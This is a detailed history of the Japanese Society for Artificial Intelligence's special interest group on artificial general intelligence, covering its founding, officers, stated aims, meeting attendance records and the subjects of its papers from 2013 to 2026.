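# The JSAI Special Interest Group on Artificial General Intelligence (SIG-AGI): founding and history

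## The society's interest groups and the informal AGI group of 2013 to 2015

The Special Interest Group on Artificial General Intelligence (SIG-AGI, 汎用人工知能研究会) is a research group within the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI, 人工知能学会). It holds meetings, usually three a year, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can handle many kinds of problem, as people can, rather than only the one it was designed for. The group began as a reading circle in Tokyo in July 2013, and JSAI officially recognised it in September 2015.

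JSAI has been Japan's learned society for AI research since 1986. It runs an annual conference, a bimonthly magazine, an online journal and a set of special interest groups (SIGs, 研究会). JSAI's *Special interest groups* (2016), a web page last revised in May 2026, lists 31 of them. Each SIG meets two to four times a year, on its own, with another learned society, or at the joint SIG meeting, where many groups have met side by side every year since 2011.

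The society has three types of special interest group (SIG). A Type 1 SIG covers a specific field, and its members report their research to one another and receive the papers in print or as files. Organisers of Type 2 SIGs, which include SIG-AGI, run their groups autonomously so that they can respond quickly to changes in their field. A Type 3 SIG has a goal and a time limit.

That autonomy is broad in practice. JSAI's *2015 年定時社員総会(第 30 回)* (2015), the papers for its general meeting of June 2015, lists 18 SIGs for the financial year ending in March 2015, 13 of them Type 2. One held a meeting alongside a RoboCup robot contest, the finance group met at a company, and a simulation group took ten people to Okinawa for a retreat. Type 2 groups can also publish papers. Under JSAI's *一般社団法人人工知能学会の研究会への投稿論文等に関する著作権規程* (2017), the society's copyright rules for SIG papers, copyright in a Type 1 paper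 passes to JSAI on submission, but Type 2 and Type 3 authors keep theirs.

The AGI group was informal, but it stayed close to the society's conference programme and publications, and the two men who did most to start it held posts in JSAI. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a researcher at Fujitsu Laboratories and later at the media company Dwango, joined JSAI's board in June 2013. In financial year 2014 he chaired the committee that oversees all the SIGs and was deputy editor of the magazine. Ryutaro Ichise, of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, chaired the Type 2 group on the semantic web and sat on the magazine's editorial committee.

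### What the founders meant by AGI

*Actuality in the field of artificial general intelligence* (Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise, 2014), a four-page survey presented at JSAI's annual conference, is the fullest statement of what these people meant by AGI. Naoya Arakawa, its first author, was then working freelance. The three called an AI general if its makers had designed it to acquire a variety of skills rather than to do a particular task. This definition is based on design and capacity to learn and sets no level of performance, so a machine with the abilities of a small child might qualify, but a program that beats every human at chess and can do nothing else would not.

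Others used the term more loosely. *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a report in the advertising-industry magazine Dentsu-ho on a Tokyo event that September, describes AGI as human-level intelligence that could pass the Turing test. The survey had explicitly doubted that the test was a suitable measure. A machine passes by convincing a person in a text conversation that it is human, which does not measure the breadth of its abilities or test anything that requires a body. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who did much to popularize the term internationally, gave the Tokyo audience a better illustration. He said a general system could learn to drive a car and then learn to drive trucks and motorcycles, including handling problems its programmers had not foreseen. JSAI's page describes AGI as having a wide scope of application and strong general abilities "like human intelligence",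 which relies slightly more on comparison with humans than the survey's description did.

In their survey, Arakawa and colleagues described AGI as an old ambition under a new name. By their account, the founders of AI wanted human-like generality and expected to reach it by manipulating symbols. This approach struggled with the fuzzy boundaries of everyday categories and with how a machine would acquire knowledge in the first place. Neural networks, the rival approach, were good at learning but weak at logic and language. Seeing no way to achieve generality, most researchers turned to "narrow AI", systems that behave intelligently in a single setting. Arakawa and colleagues dated the revival of AGI to a 2006 book of papers, *Artificial General Intelligence*, and to the yearly AGI conferences that began in 2008. They attributed it to faster computers and to advances in brain science, learning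 theory and robotics.

They named four obstacles. The first was the frame problem. A machine choosing what to do must find the relevant facts and ignore the rest, which can take impractically long. They thought an associative system might avoid this because the relevant facts would tend to come up first. The second was symbol grounding, the problem of how a sign gets its meaning from interaction with the world. The third was language, where the difficulty for neural networks in particular was that a finite set of rules yields endless new sentences. The fourth was imagination, the ability to represent what is not here and now, such as the past, the future or another person's point of view.

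The survey covered several approaches to these problems without choosing a best one: cognitive architectures (designs for a whole mind, with its parts and their connections), robots that develop as infants do, machine learning, brain-inspired systems and language processing. It also covered Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that combines learning from reward with a formal version of Occam's razor. No computer can run AIXI. The survey listed the combination of deep learning and reinforcement learning, then very new, as one of the hottest areas.

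Expert polls between 2009 and 2011 had put AGI a few decades away. The survey treated such dates with caution, citing work by Armstrong and Sotala, who found that experts had been giving the same estimate for decades. To base a forecast on more than hope, it recommended listing the cognitive functions and the available techniques and identifying the gaps.

### From the Fujitsu symposium to the reading group

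Arakawa, who kept a blog in English, is again the main source for the events themselves. The posts are unsigned, but Arakawa's slides cite one of them, the philosophical memorandum *Phenomenology of Artefacts* (2014), as his own. The two relevant posts are *AGI in Japan, 2014* (2014), published on 11 July 2014, and a sequel dated 20 November 2015 on the blog page headed *Thought on Architecture* (2015). Arakawa wrote as a colleague of the organisers, soon after the events. The head counts for the group and its sessions are his estimates. His dates agree with JSAI's records at the several points where they can be compared.

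Arakawa's account opens with a symposium on the technological singularity that Fujitsu held in September 2012. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the term for the moment when AI becomes general enough to build things more intelligent than itself. As far as Arakawa knew, the symposium was the first public presentation on AGI in Japan. JSAI's magazine printed the proceedings in Japanese in May 2013. Around the start of that year, Takuya Matsuda of Kobe University published a popular book on the same theme, *The Year 2045 Problem*. The Japanese public thus learned of AGI through the prediction of a singularity. The 2014 survey treated that prediction coolly, remarking that Kurzweil offered no concrete recipe.

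AGI-12, the fifth annual AGI conference, met at Oxford University from 8 to 11 December 2012, according to *AGI 2013*, an announcement on the Logic List. Goertzel chaired the conference, and its proceedings included a paper by Yamakawa on the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, which he thought might suggest a way around the frame problem. Nearly three years later, in the talk that Dentsu-ho reported, Yamakawa said that attending the conference had led him to start AGI activities in Japan. He was recalling events at a moment of success, but his account is plausible because the reading group followed within eight months of the conference.

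Some JSAI members with an interest in AGI organised the informal group towards the summer of 2013 to work through the 2006 book that Goertzel had edited with Cassio Pennachin. They first met in Tokyo in July and then monthly. *AGI Japan Meeting No 2*, which a second participant posted on a Hokkaido University website on 27 August 2013, confirms that regular meetings began that July. This participant had brought Goertzel to the second meeting as a surprise, and cheerfully noted that this is not usually done in Japan. Arakawa, writing much later, says only that the group invited Goertzel. The difference is small, but the Hokkaido post gives a better idea of how informal the group was.

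After a year, the group had about 20 members, a web page and a Facebook group. It had moved from the book to articles on cognitive architectures and was planning a book of its own. Arakawa already called it a special interest group but noted that JSAI had not yet recognised it. The society's list of SIGs for that financial year includes no AGI group.

### The magazine issue and the conference sessions

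JSAI printed 3,570 copies of the May 2014 issue of its magazine, which carried a special feature on AGI. The contents page, JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 29 No. 3* (2014), lists an introduction by Yamakawa and Ichise, an overview of the field by Goertzel, an explanation of AIXI by Ryota Kobayashi and Akiko Aizawa, an article on the year 2045 by Matsuda, and a report on the 2013 AGI conference by Arakawa and Rafal Rzepka. Hitoshi Matsubara, who became president of JSAI the following month, wrote about his expectations of AGI. Yamakawa and Ichise closed the feature with a report on the Japanese group's activities, which the 2014 survey cites under a title that refers to the founding of an AGI "reading circle" (輪読会). JSAI had therefore published a report on the group more than a year before giving it any status.

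The longest item was a translation of a roadmap by Sam Adams and eleven co-authors, first published in English in 2012. Seven people, including Yamakawa, Ichise and Rzepka, worked on the Japanese text, *人間レベルの汎用人工知能の実現に向けた展望* (2014). According to its abstract, the roadmap takes its main themes from developmental psychology and proposes seven scenarios as milestones, with tasks and environments suited to testing an AGI. The roadmap fit the survey's call for something firmer than forecasts.

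The issue is dated 1 May 2014. JSAI held its annual conference in Matsuyama from 12 to 15 May, with 1,005 participants, which is consistent with Arakawa's "1000+". One of its 28 organised sessions was on AGI, in two parts. Arakawa put the audience at more than 50, which is more than twice the membership of the reading group and about one in twenty participants at a conference with 14 parallel tracks.

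The survey opened the first part, as a tutorial. The second part began with *Feasibility of the Artificial General Intelligence*, by Yuuji Ichisugi of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). Ichisugi (2014) argued that Japan, with its ageing population and scarce resources, would need AGI to keep up productivity, because machines would have to do tasks that only people had seemed able to do. Ichisugi saw working out the architecture of the whole human brain as a promising way to build AGI, but also warned that such a useful technology carried risks and would need suitable regulation.

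The session's panel also covered social questions, as did a separate public event that JSAI held with the distributor of the science-fiction film *Transcendence*. JSAI's *大会論文集* (2014), the conference's proceedings page, advertises the event as "Evelyn's Dream". Arakawa estimated that a few dozen people came.

The 2015 conference, in Hakodate, again had a two-part AGI session. The first part dealt mainly with models of the hippocampus, Yamakawa's subject at Oxford, and the second mainly with the social and ethical aspects of AI. Ichisugi's paper the year before had covered both brain models and social consequences.

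### The Whole Brain Architecture study group

The brain models came largely from a second group, the Whole Brain Architecture study group, which Yamakawa, Ichisugi and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo set up in 2013. From that December it held monthly seminars open to anyone. By mid-2014 the Tokyo seminars were drawing about 200 people, ten times the membership of the reading group. Its organisers were also JSAI members acting in a personal capacity.

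The reading group and the study group both involved Yamakawa and had the same final goal, but they differed in method. The reading group had not committed to one, and its members read across the field, including work on AIXI and robots, to find out what others had tried. The study group started with an approach based on the brain and wanted to implement it. Ichisugi proposed interpreting each organ of the brain as the simplest machine-learning component that could do its job, then connecting the components as the brain connects its parts. Yamakawa added a method for inventing the components, which was to take a computation that, according to theory, an intelligent system needs, find the brain circuit that seems to perform it, and study that circuit for hints towards a new algorithm.

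The argument for working this way is that it narrows the search for a design. Yamakawa (2021) later wrote in *The whole brain architecture approach* that computational mechanisms can be combined in so many ways that the number of possible designs stands in the way of AGI. The brain is a general intelligence that already exists, so a developer who considers only brain-like designs has far fewer to try. An agreed plan of the parts also lets different teams each build one. The argument depends on knowing the brain's plan well enough to copy it, and Yamakawa and co-authors conceded in the 2014 survey that nobody yet understood the brain well enough to build a computer simply by imitating it. They offered the brain as a strong hint.

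The whole brain architecture side was the first to gain money and institutions. In July 2014 Arakawa still described AGI research in Japan as grass-roots work without major funding. That November Dwango opened an AI laboratory, which Yamakawa came to head, with Ichisugi and Matsuo as visiting researchers. In August 2015 the study group's organisers founded a non-profit, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), to build a community of researchers around the approach and seek companies as supporting members. WBAI ran its first hackathon in September, and the winning students went to Lyon in November, where it held a workshop at a conference on brain-inspired architectures. The reading group, which had grown up among the society's members, received official standing from the society in September 2015.

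## Recognition in 2015, the officers and the stated purpose

SIG-AGI first appeared in public as a JSAI group in September 2015, but the society's board had probably approved it some months earlier. JSAI's *2016年定時社員総会(第31回)* (2016), the papers for its June 2016 general meeting, summarises every board meeting in the financial year and records two decisions on new SIGs. The 22 directors present on 17 April 2015 unanimously approved a proposal to establish new groups, and the 20 present on 17 July unanimously approved an item on creating new groups. The only SIG business on 11 September was the coming joint SIG meeting.

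Neither entry names a group. JSAI gained three that year, on web science, medical AI and AGI, bringing its total from 18 to 21. The web science group held a launch event on 4 July, so it was presumably approved in April. The medical AI group held its first meeting on 29 September and SIG-AGI its founding symposium the next day, which would fit approval in July, though this is only a guess from the timing. The plan of activities for the general meeting on 12 June does not settle the matter, because it omits both SIG-AGI and the web science group, whose launch was only three weeks away.

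Yamakawa's part in the decision depends on whether the board approved SIG-AGI in April or July. Until 12 June 2015, the future SIG-AGI chair sat on the board and chaired the committee that oversees the SIGs and handles proposals for new ones. His deputy, Kiyoshi Izumi of the University of Tokyo, then took over the committee. In April, Yamakawa was therefore still running the committee responsible for the proposal, but by July he had left both posts. Shusaku Tsumoto of Shimane University, the first chair of the new medical AI group, left the board at the same time as Yamakawa.

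JSAI's individual membership rose from 3,201 to 3,805 in the year to March 2016, and its corporate membership rose from 40 to 67. Membership had fallen for years after the 2008 financial crisis and began to rise only in 2013. SIG-AGI was one of several new ventures in a year of growth, so its approval is weak evidence that JSAI's directors had any particular view of AGI.

### The founding symposium

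The symposium took place on the morning of Wednesday 30 September 2015 at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. It lasted an hour and three quarters, and admission was free. SIG-AGI (2015) invited anyone interested in AGI research and gave Ichise as the contact for enquiries. Yamakawa opened the meeting, Goertzel spoke for an hour, Ichise described the current state of AGI research for fifteen minutes, and a fifteen-minute discussion followed.

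Goertzel, whom the programme introduced as president of the AGI Society, planned a talk titled "The Value of Embodiment for Artificial General Intelligence". Embodiment here means having a physical or simulated body through which a system perceives and acts. According to the abstract, Goertzel intended to review how AGI differs from narrow AI and then ask how much a rich and capable body matters to AGI. The talk was to compare the advantages and drawbacks of virtual and robot bodies. It was also to discuss the practical difficulty of connecting early AGI systems to robots, present an architecture meant to overcome some of the problems, and give examples of perception and action guiding abstract thought.

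The subject suited an audience that knew the 2014 survey. Symbol grounding was one of the survey's four obstacles, and a system without a body has little interaction with the world through which to ground its symbols. The abstract treats the value of a body as a question of degree and engineering, and does not claim that general intelligence is impossible without one.

After the symposium, there were talks about how AGI groups around the world, including WBAI and OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project to build an AGI, might work together on open research. The talks were exploratory, but they show that the organisers wanted foreign partners from the start. Goertzel had already visited the reading group in 2013.

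On the same day AIST, the national research institute where Ichisugi worked, held the founding symposium of its Artificial Intelligence Research Center, with JSAI as a supporting organisation. AIST had set up the centre in May under Jun'ichi Tsujii. In July NEDO, a government agency that funds industrial technology, had announced its own plan for an AI centre of excellence. SIG-AGI was much smaller, a volunteer group that ran a programme of meetings. The timing helps to explain why its first notice recommended AGI as a field worth investing in, since Japanese public bodies were then deciding what to fund.

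In January 2016, JSAI's magazine published a report on the SIG-AGI symposium, alongside announcements of the web science and medical AI groups.

### The founders and first officers

SIG-AGI began with four officers. Yamakawa, of the Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, was chair (主査), and Ichise, of the National Institute of Informatics, was lead secretary (主幹事). The two secretaries (幹事) were Arakawa, who now also worked at the Dwango laboratory, and Satoru Shimada of ZMP, a robotics company. These four set up the official group, though the notice does not use the word "founder".

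Three of the four officers worked for companies, which was unusual for a JSAI group. Of the 21 SIGs in the society's list for financial year 2015, SIG-AGI was the only one whose chair worked for a company, while the other 20 chairs worked for universities or public research institutes. Dwango supported the group by paying salaries and by hosting its first research meeting that December.

The secretaries' job included organising meetings. In the plan for financial year 2016, Arakawa was responsible for the autumn meeting and Shimada for the March meeting.

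Yamakawa and Ichise remained active elsewhere in JSAI. Yamakawa was deputy editor of the magazine in financial year 2015, and at the society's conference in Hakodate that spring he was a panelist in a public debate held by its ethics committee. Ichise was a senior member of the editorial board and still chaired the SIG on the semantic web, so for a time he was an officer of two groups. Both men also belonged to a five-member committee under JSAI's president, Matsubara, that was planning a new book series.

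Yamakawa and Ichise took over the magazine in 2016. JSAI's *2017年定時社員総会(第32回)* (2017), the papers for the following year's general meeting, lists Yamakawa as editor-in-chief and Ichise as his deputy, and they held the same posts in financial year 2017. The editorial board was also responsible for the society's journal. The magazine's print run rose from 3,876 copies in May 2016 to 5,382 in January 2018. In July 2017 it began a lecture series called "The Singularity and AI", and that November it ran a feature on brain science and AI. Both subjects were close to Yamakawa's interests, but the magazine had dozens of editors and also ran features on subjects such as property and advertising that year, so it was clearly not a means of promoting AGI.

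### Changes of officers and of status

All four officers were still in place in financial year 2016. The next year, Yamakawa and Ichise swapped posts. JSAI's *2018年定時社員総会(第33回)* (2018), which covers April 2017 to March 2018, lists Ichise as chair and Yamakawa as lead secretary. Arakawa and Shimada stayed on as secretaries, though Shimada had by then moved to Aerosense, a drone company.

JSAI gave no reason for the exchange, and there is no sign of a dispute. Lead secretaries commonly succeeded chairs, as happened between 2015 and 2017 in the groups on the semantic web, AI in society and the fundamental problems of AI. Ichise was also freer to take the post after handing the semantic web group over to Kouji Kozaki of Osaka University. Another chair, Noriaki Mitsunaga of the AI Challenge group, also stepped down and stayed on as lead secretary in the same year.

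Yamakawa became chair again at some point between the spring of 2018 and February 2021, and he still held the post in November 2021 and March 2026. The lists of 2015, 2021 and 2026 all name him as chair, but Ichise led SIG-AGI for at least one year between 2015 and 2021.

The lead secretary is now Rafal Rzepka, who contributed to the magazine's 2014 AGI feature. Yamakawa held the post in financial year 2017, between Ichise's first term and Rzepka's. Rzepka took over after that year and no later than March 2026. The leading posts have thus gone to people who were active in AGI work in Japan before the group was officially recognised.

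JSAI's description of the group's formal status also changed. The society's report for financial year 2015 lists SIG-AGI as a Type 2 SIG. The reports for the next two years list it as the only SIG in Type 3, the time-limited category.

One explanation is that SIG-AGI started as a Type 3 group and the first report listed it in the wrong place. That report has no Type 3 heading and puts SIG-AGI at the end of the Type 2 list, directly after the group on interactive information access, which had been Type 3 the year before. In March 2016 the board had approved moving Type 3 activity to Type 2, but the record of that decision doesn't identify a group. It probably concerned the information access group, which appears as Type 2 in every later list, and whoever compiled the report may have moved SIG-AGI along with it by mistake. Alternatively, JSAI may have changed SIG-AGI from Type 2 to Type 3 in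 2016, but the board's recorded business for the year to March 2016 contains no such decision.

If the explanation is right, JSAI recognized SIG-AGI in 2015 only for a limited time and later gave it an open-ended place. JSAI (2026) lists it as one of 24 Type 2 groups in financial year 2025, out of 30 SIGs. The medical AI group of 2015 is in the same list, but the web science group is not.

### The stated purpose

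SIG-AGI's meeting notices usually open with a paragraph on what AGI is and why the group exists. The 2015, 2021 and 2026 versions use almost the same words to define AGI research as aiming to develop AI that, like people, has a sufficiently broad range of application and a strong ability to generalise. A system generalises when it copes with cases that differ from those it has learned from.

Although three of the first officers wrote the 2014 survey, the group's definition is based on what a system can do, while the survey's was based on what its makers had designed it to do. A program built for one purpose could therefore meet the group's definition if it turned out to handle a great many others. Neither definition gives a test for deciding when a system has become general enough.

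SIG-AGI's account of how feasible AGI is changed more. In its first notice, SIG-AGI wrote that people had seen the goal as difficult, but that recent progress in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, gave reason to expect innovation. By February 2021, SIG-AGI (2021) was writing that AGI had seemed extremely hard to achieve before 2010, that deep learning had since stimulated its development, and that research had sped up again in the 2020s. In the notice for its March 2026 meeting, SIG-AGI (2026) wrote that research had accelerated greatly in the 2020s and that more and more of it was practical, and did not mention difficulty.

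In all three statements, the group expresses growing confidence about the pace of research, but it does not predict when AGI will arrive or claim that it already has. In this respect it kept to the 2014 survey's caution about forecasts.

In its 2015 statement of purpose, the group called AGI a research area of high investment value, arguing that a goal once thought out of reach had become a reasonable bet. The 2021 version kept this description, though it fit awkwardly with the news that research was speeding up. The 2026 version dropped it, at a time when researchers had little need to persuade anyone that AI was worth investing in.

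Later versions of the stated purpose also dropped the references to other countries. The 2015 notice opened with the growth of AGI research "mainly in the West" and presented SIG-AGI as a body to support such work in Japan as well. The later versions give the purpose as supporting the promotion of research in the field, without naming a country. The group has continued to work mainly in Japan and in Japanese, so this is a change of emphasis. By 2021 the organisers could take for granted the presence in Japan of a research programme they had been trying to bring in from abroad in 2015.

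The group's general profile on the event site where it advertised the symposium described rising research activity on both AGI and the technological singularity. The symposium notice on the same page was otherwise very similar but mentioned only AGI, as did the notices of 2021 and 2026. The word "singularity" was already familiar to the Japanese public and may have helped newcomers recognise the subject, but the organisers evidently did not regard the singularity as part of their research aim.

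SIG-AGI's stated aim allows any approach, as the reading group had done, although Yamakawa himself favoured designs based on the brain.

JSAI's description of the group, on its page about the SIGs, also includes the effects of AGI on society, which are not in the group's three statements. The people involved had already addressed these effects in their sessions at JSAI's conferences.

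## Meetings and attendance in the society's annual reports

SIG-AGI usually meets in late summer, in November or December, and in February or March. The best evidence is from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), whose general meeting papers list the date, number of talks and attendance for each SIG's meetings in the previous financial year.

The founding symposium in September 2015 was not numbered. The first numbered meeting, held at Dwango that December, had 12 talks and 80 attendees. The table below covers meetings 1 to 14 and 27 to 32. According to SIG-AGI's numbering, meetings 15 to 26 took place in the four financial years from April 2020 to March 2024.

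In the talks column, "5+1" means five ordinary talks and one invited talk. "Joint event" means the yearly joint SIG meeting, and "separate meeting" means one that SIG-AGI held at another time. NII is the National Institute of Informatics.

| Meeting | Date | Place or setting | Talks | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 December 2015 | Dwango | 12+0 | 80 |
| 2 | 28 March 2016 | NII | 4+2 | 90 |
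| 3 | 12 September 2016 | Ginza Shochiku Square | 5+1 | 20 |
| 4 | 15 December 2016 | NII | 7+1 | 70 |
| 5 | 27 March 2017 | NII | 8+0 | not given |
| 6 | 15 September 2017 | Ginza Shochiku Square | 9+2 | 60 |
| 7 | 24 November 2017 | Joint event, Keio University | 7+1 | 120 |
| 8 | 20 March 2018 | NII | 9+1 | 40 |
| 9 | 30 August 2018 | NII | 6+1 | 55 |
| 10 | 22 November 2018 | Joint event, Keio University | 5+1 | 162 |
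| 11 | 15 March 2019 | NII | 7+1 | 42 |
| 12 | 30 August 2019 | NII | 8+1 | 40 |
| 13 | 22 November 2019 | Joint event, Keio University | 9+1 | 160 |
| 14 | 15 February 2020 | University of Tokyo | 10+1 | 50 |
| 27 | 8 August 2024 | Separate meeting | 5+1 | 106 |
| 28 | 20 December 2024 | Joint event | 8+1 | 140 |
| 29 | 17 March 2025 | Separate meeting | 7+0 | 48 |
| 30 | 1 August 2025 | Separate meeting | 5+1 | 34 |
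| 31 | 1 December 2025 | Joint event | 10+0 | 177 |
| 32 | 19 March 2026 | Separate meeting | 6+1 | 34 |

The programme has stayed about the same size. These 20 meetings had 147 ordinary talks, or about seven each, and 16 of the meetings had at least one invited talk. Half of the first 14 meetings took place at NII, where Ichise worked, and the rest were elsewhere in Tokyo or at Keio's Yagami campus in neighbouring Yokohama. Some other JSAI groups travelled much further, including three that met at a resort hotel in Hokkaido in March 2017.

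### Reading the attendance figures

Many of the attendance figures look like estimates, since every one recorded for SIG-AGI's numbered meetings up to March 2018 is a multiple of ten. A difference of ten people between two early meetings therefore means little. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence gave no attendance for SIG-AGI in March 2017, or for nearly any other group that met that month, probably because staff had to compile the report before the figures came in.

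SIG-AGI's five sessions at joint events drew an average of 152 people, while the separate meetings with a recorded attendance averaged 55. This difference is larger than any effect of rounding. Someone who comes to the joint event for a session on medical AI can easily attend the AGI session too. According to JSAI's *合同研究会 2019* (2019), the programme booklet for that year's event, admission was free for both speakers and listeners. Visitors wrote down the ID number from their name badge at the entrance to each session.

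A person who went to several rooms could therefore appear in several groups' figures. The room counts for 2019 add up to about 1,150, but JSAI reported 742 people at the whole event. SIG-AGI's figure of 160 that year is best understood as a count of everyone who entered its room, some of whom may have stayed for only one talk.

For this reason, the joint sessions should be compared only with one another and with other groups' sessions at the same event. The next table compares them this way, with the share calculated as SIG-AGI's room count divided by the number of people at the whole event.

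| Year | People at the joint event | At SIG-AGI's session | Share | Rank among the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 773 | 120 | 16% | 3rd |
| 2018 | 801 | 162 | 20% | 3rd |
| 2019 | 742 | 160 | 22% | 1st |
| 2024 | 1,005 | 140 | 14% | 1st |
| 2025 | 1,372 | 177 | 13% | 1st |

SIG-AGI had the highest attendance of any group in 2019, 2024 and 2025. In 2018 it came behind the medical AI group (195 people) and the group on fundamental problems of AI (200). The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence noted that the fundamental problems group had held its session jointly with another symposium, which probably increased its attendance. The ranking is good evidence that AGI interests people across the society, because all the groups drew on the same crowd. The comparison is imperfect because a group with ten talks has more time to attract visitors than a group with two.

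SIG-AGI's share could have fallen without a decline in interest. The 2019 event lasted two days and had 17 groups, while the 2025 event lasted three days and had 18. Many of the additional visitors in 2025 may not have been there on the day SIG-AGI met.

Attendance at separate meetings better indicates how many people will make a trip for AGI alone, and it has shown no lasting growth. The first two meetings drew 80 and 90 people, while the two separate meetings in financial year 2025 drew 34 each. The only lower figure in the table is 20, in September 2016. Over the same ten years, JSAI's individual membership rose from about 3,800 to about 6,100, and attendance at its annual conference rose from 1,169 to 4,940. AGI also went from a fringe ambition to the declared aim of large companies. People curious about AGI can now hear about it in many other places, which may partly explain the lower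 attendance.

Meeting 27, in August 2024, drew 106 people, about twice the usual number for a separate meeting, although its programme of five talks and one invited talk was ordinary. The next separate meeting drew 48.

An attendance of 34 is normal for a JSAI group. In financial year 2025, attendance at meetings outside the joint event ranged from 7 for the natural computing group to 281 for the finance group (JSAI, 2026). About half of these meetings drew 40 people or fewer. SIG-AGI is unusual mainly in how much its attendance rises at the joint event.

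### Where the records disagree

The society's reports cover each joint event twice, in the individual groups' tables and in a list for the whole event, and the two do not always match. For meeting 28, in December 2024, JSAI (2025) has eight ordinary talks and one invited talk in SIG-AGI's table, but six ordinary talks and one invited talk in the event list. Speakers may have joined or withdrawn after one of the lists was drawn up, but the report does not show which figure is right.

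The counts also differ for Meeting 13, in November 2019, with 9+1 talks in the group's table and 11+1 in the event list. JSAI's *第13回汎用人工知能研究会* (2019), the meeting's page on the public platform J-STAGE, lists 11 papers. Ten talks are unlikely to have produced 11 papers, so the table's figure is probably too low.

However, the papers do not fully confirm the higher figure, because an invited speaker may also submit a paper. JSAI's *第12回汎用人工知能研究会* (2019) lists nine papers for the August meeting, which had eight ordinary talks and one invited talk. If the invited speaker in November also submitted a paper, there were ten ordinary talks at that meeting, a number that appears in neither list.

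The reports also give the wrong date for the 2017 joint event, listing it as Friday 25 and Saturday 26 November. That Friday was the 24th, the date in SIG-AGI's own table. For the 2024 event, the summary at the front of the report gives an attendance of 948, but the detailed entry gives 1,005. The table above uses 1,005 because the following year's report repeats it.

None of these differences changes the overall picture. They do mean that the total of 147 ordinary talks could be off by a few.

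### Phases of activity

SIG-AGI's history can be divided by where and how the group met. This division is an interpretation of the records, not the group's own account, and the dates of the move online and back are approximate.

SIG-AGI held six meetings from December 2015 to September 2017, all separately and in person. It did not take part in the joint events of November 2015, six weeks after its founding symposium, and November 2016, but met by itself a month after each. The group began holding three meetings a year in financial year 2016, its first full year.

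In November 2017 SIG-AGI moved its end-of-year meeting to the joint event. The group still held three meetings a year, but this one now had a larger audience than the other two. The arrangement remained in place in December 2025.

The COVID-19 pandemic ended the run of in-person meetings. SIG-AGI held its 14th meeting on 15 February 2020. One week later, another group had to cancel its meeting in Osaka, and 14 of the society's 24 groups had cancelled a meeting because of the pandemic by the end of March. The group on passing on knowledge and skills met online on 13 March.

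JSAI then moved its largest event, the June 2020 conference, online as well. JSAI's *2021 年定時社員総会（第 36 回）* (2021) records that the conference was planned for Kumamoto but was held online from 9 to 12 June. SIG-AGI probably moved its meetings online at about the same time. The numbering of its meetings shows that the pandemic did not reduce how many it held over the next four years, which would have been hard if the group had waited to meet in person.

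The return to physical venues was well under way by 2023. JSAI's *2024 年定時社員総会（第 39 回）* (2024) reports that the June 2023 conference was held both online and in Kumamoto, in the same hall the society had booked three years earlier. The joint event that year drew 757 people, slightly more than in 2019. In financial years 2024 and 2025, the society's list of special support for SIGs still had an entry about COVID-19 and Zoom. June 2023 is therefore a reasonable date for the start of hybrid meetings across the society, though individual groups may have changed earlier or later.

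These changes of format make attendance harder to compare over time. People who join online don't have to travel, so the 34 who attended in 2025 may have made less effort than the 40 who attended in 2019. This makes the lack of growth in the separate meetings more striking.

### Activity outside the numbered meetings

SIG-AGI has also held smaller events and taken part in the society's annual conference. Fifteen people met at a café in Tokyo on 12 October 2017 to exchange views and hear one invited talk. It was the smallest gathering in the group's records, closer in size to the 2013 reading group than to a research meeting.

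The society's conference in Nagoya that May had included a session on AGI and its social impact, a theme the AGI sessions of 2014 and 2015 had also covered. The society counted 2,540 participants at the conference, up from 1,605 the year before. The conference's public debate on ethics and a student session on AI and unemployment also dealt with the social effects of AI.

SIG-AGI held another conference session in Niigata on 5 June 2019, with six ordinary talks and one invited talk. About 50 people attended, roughly as many as Arakawa had estimated for the AGI session in Matsuyama five years earlier. Attendance was also close to the usual figure for the group's separate meetings, even though the conference, like the joint event, drew a large crowd. Conference participants must choose among many parallel sessions and, unlike visitors to the joint event, have paid to attend.

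SIG-AGI planned its 33rd meeting for July 2026 and its 34th for the joint event of 3 to 5 December. A third meeting early in 2027 would give the group its usual three for the year. The society is due to publish the year's attendance figures in the papers for its general meeting in mid-2027.

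## What was presented: papers and invited talks

SIG-AGI's papers are free to read on J-STAGE. Those from March 2016, September 2017, August 2019 and February 2020 did not appear there until 16 September 2021, but by August 2023, papers were going online on the day of the meeting.

Some early talks have no paper there. JSAI's *The 2nd SIG-AGI* (2016), the contents page for the March 2016 meeting, lists two papers, numbered 1 and 4, although the meeting had four ordinary talks and two invited ones. The number of papers is therefore only a rough guide to what people presented.

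### The subjects of the papers

The first issue, from December 2015, has 12 papers. *The 14th SIG-AGI* (2020) has nine, and *The 31st SIG-AGI* (2025) has ten. The table puts each paper in one category, based on the main subject of its abstract. The brain-inspired category covers models of the brain and methods that borrow a mechanism from it. The language-model category covers building, testing or using models trained on text. "Social effects or risk" covers jobs, law, ethics and the control of advanced AI. All other papers are under "other architectures and methods."

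| Subject | Issue 1 (2015) | Issue 14 (2020) | Issue 31 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired models | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Other architectures and learning methods | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Language models | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Social effects or risk | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 10 |

Some of these papers could be classified differently. Two papers in issue 31, one on the philosophy of norms and one on how people misread AI output, end by linking their subjects to alignment, the problem of making AI act on the goals and values people intend. Counting them as work on risk would raise the total for that category from four to six. The zero for brain-inspired models also exaggerates the decline, since the next meeting included a talk from the telecoms company NTT on networks whose units fire in pulses, like nerve cells.

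Work on social effects and risk nearly disappeared and then came back. By the same rule, it accounts for one of the 11 papers in JSAI's *The 6th SIG-AGI* (2017), one of the nine in JSAI's *The 12th SIG-AGI* (2019) and none in issue 14. It then accounts for two of seven in JSAI's *The 24th SIG-AGI* (2023), three of 11 in JSAI's *The 26th SIG-AGI* (2024), one of seven in JSAI's *The 28th SIG-AGI* (2024) and four of seven in JSAI's *The 29th SIG-AGI* (2025). With issue 31 included, these later issues contain 14 such papers out of 42, or a third, the same share as in 2015.

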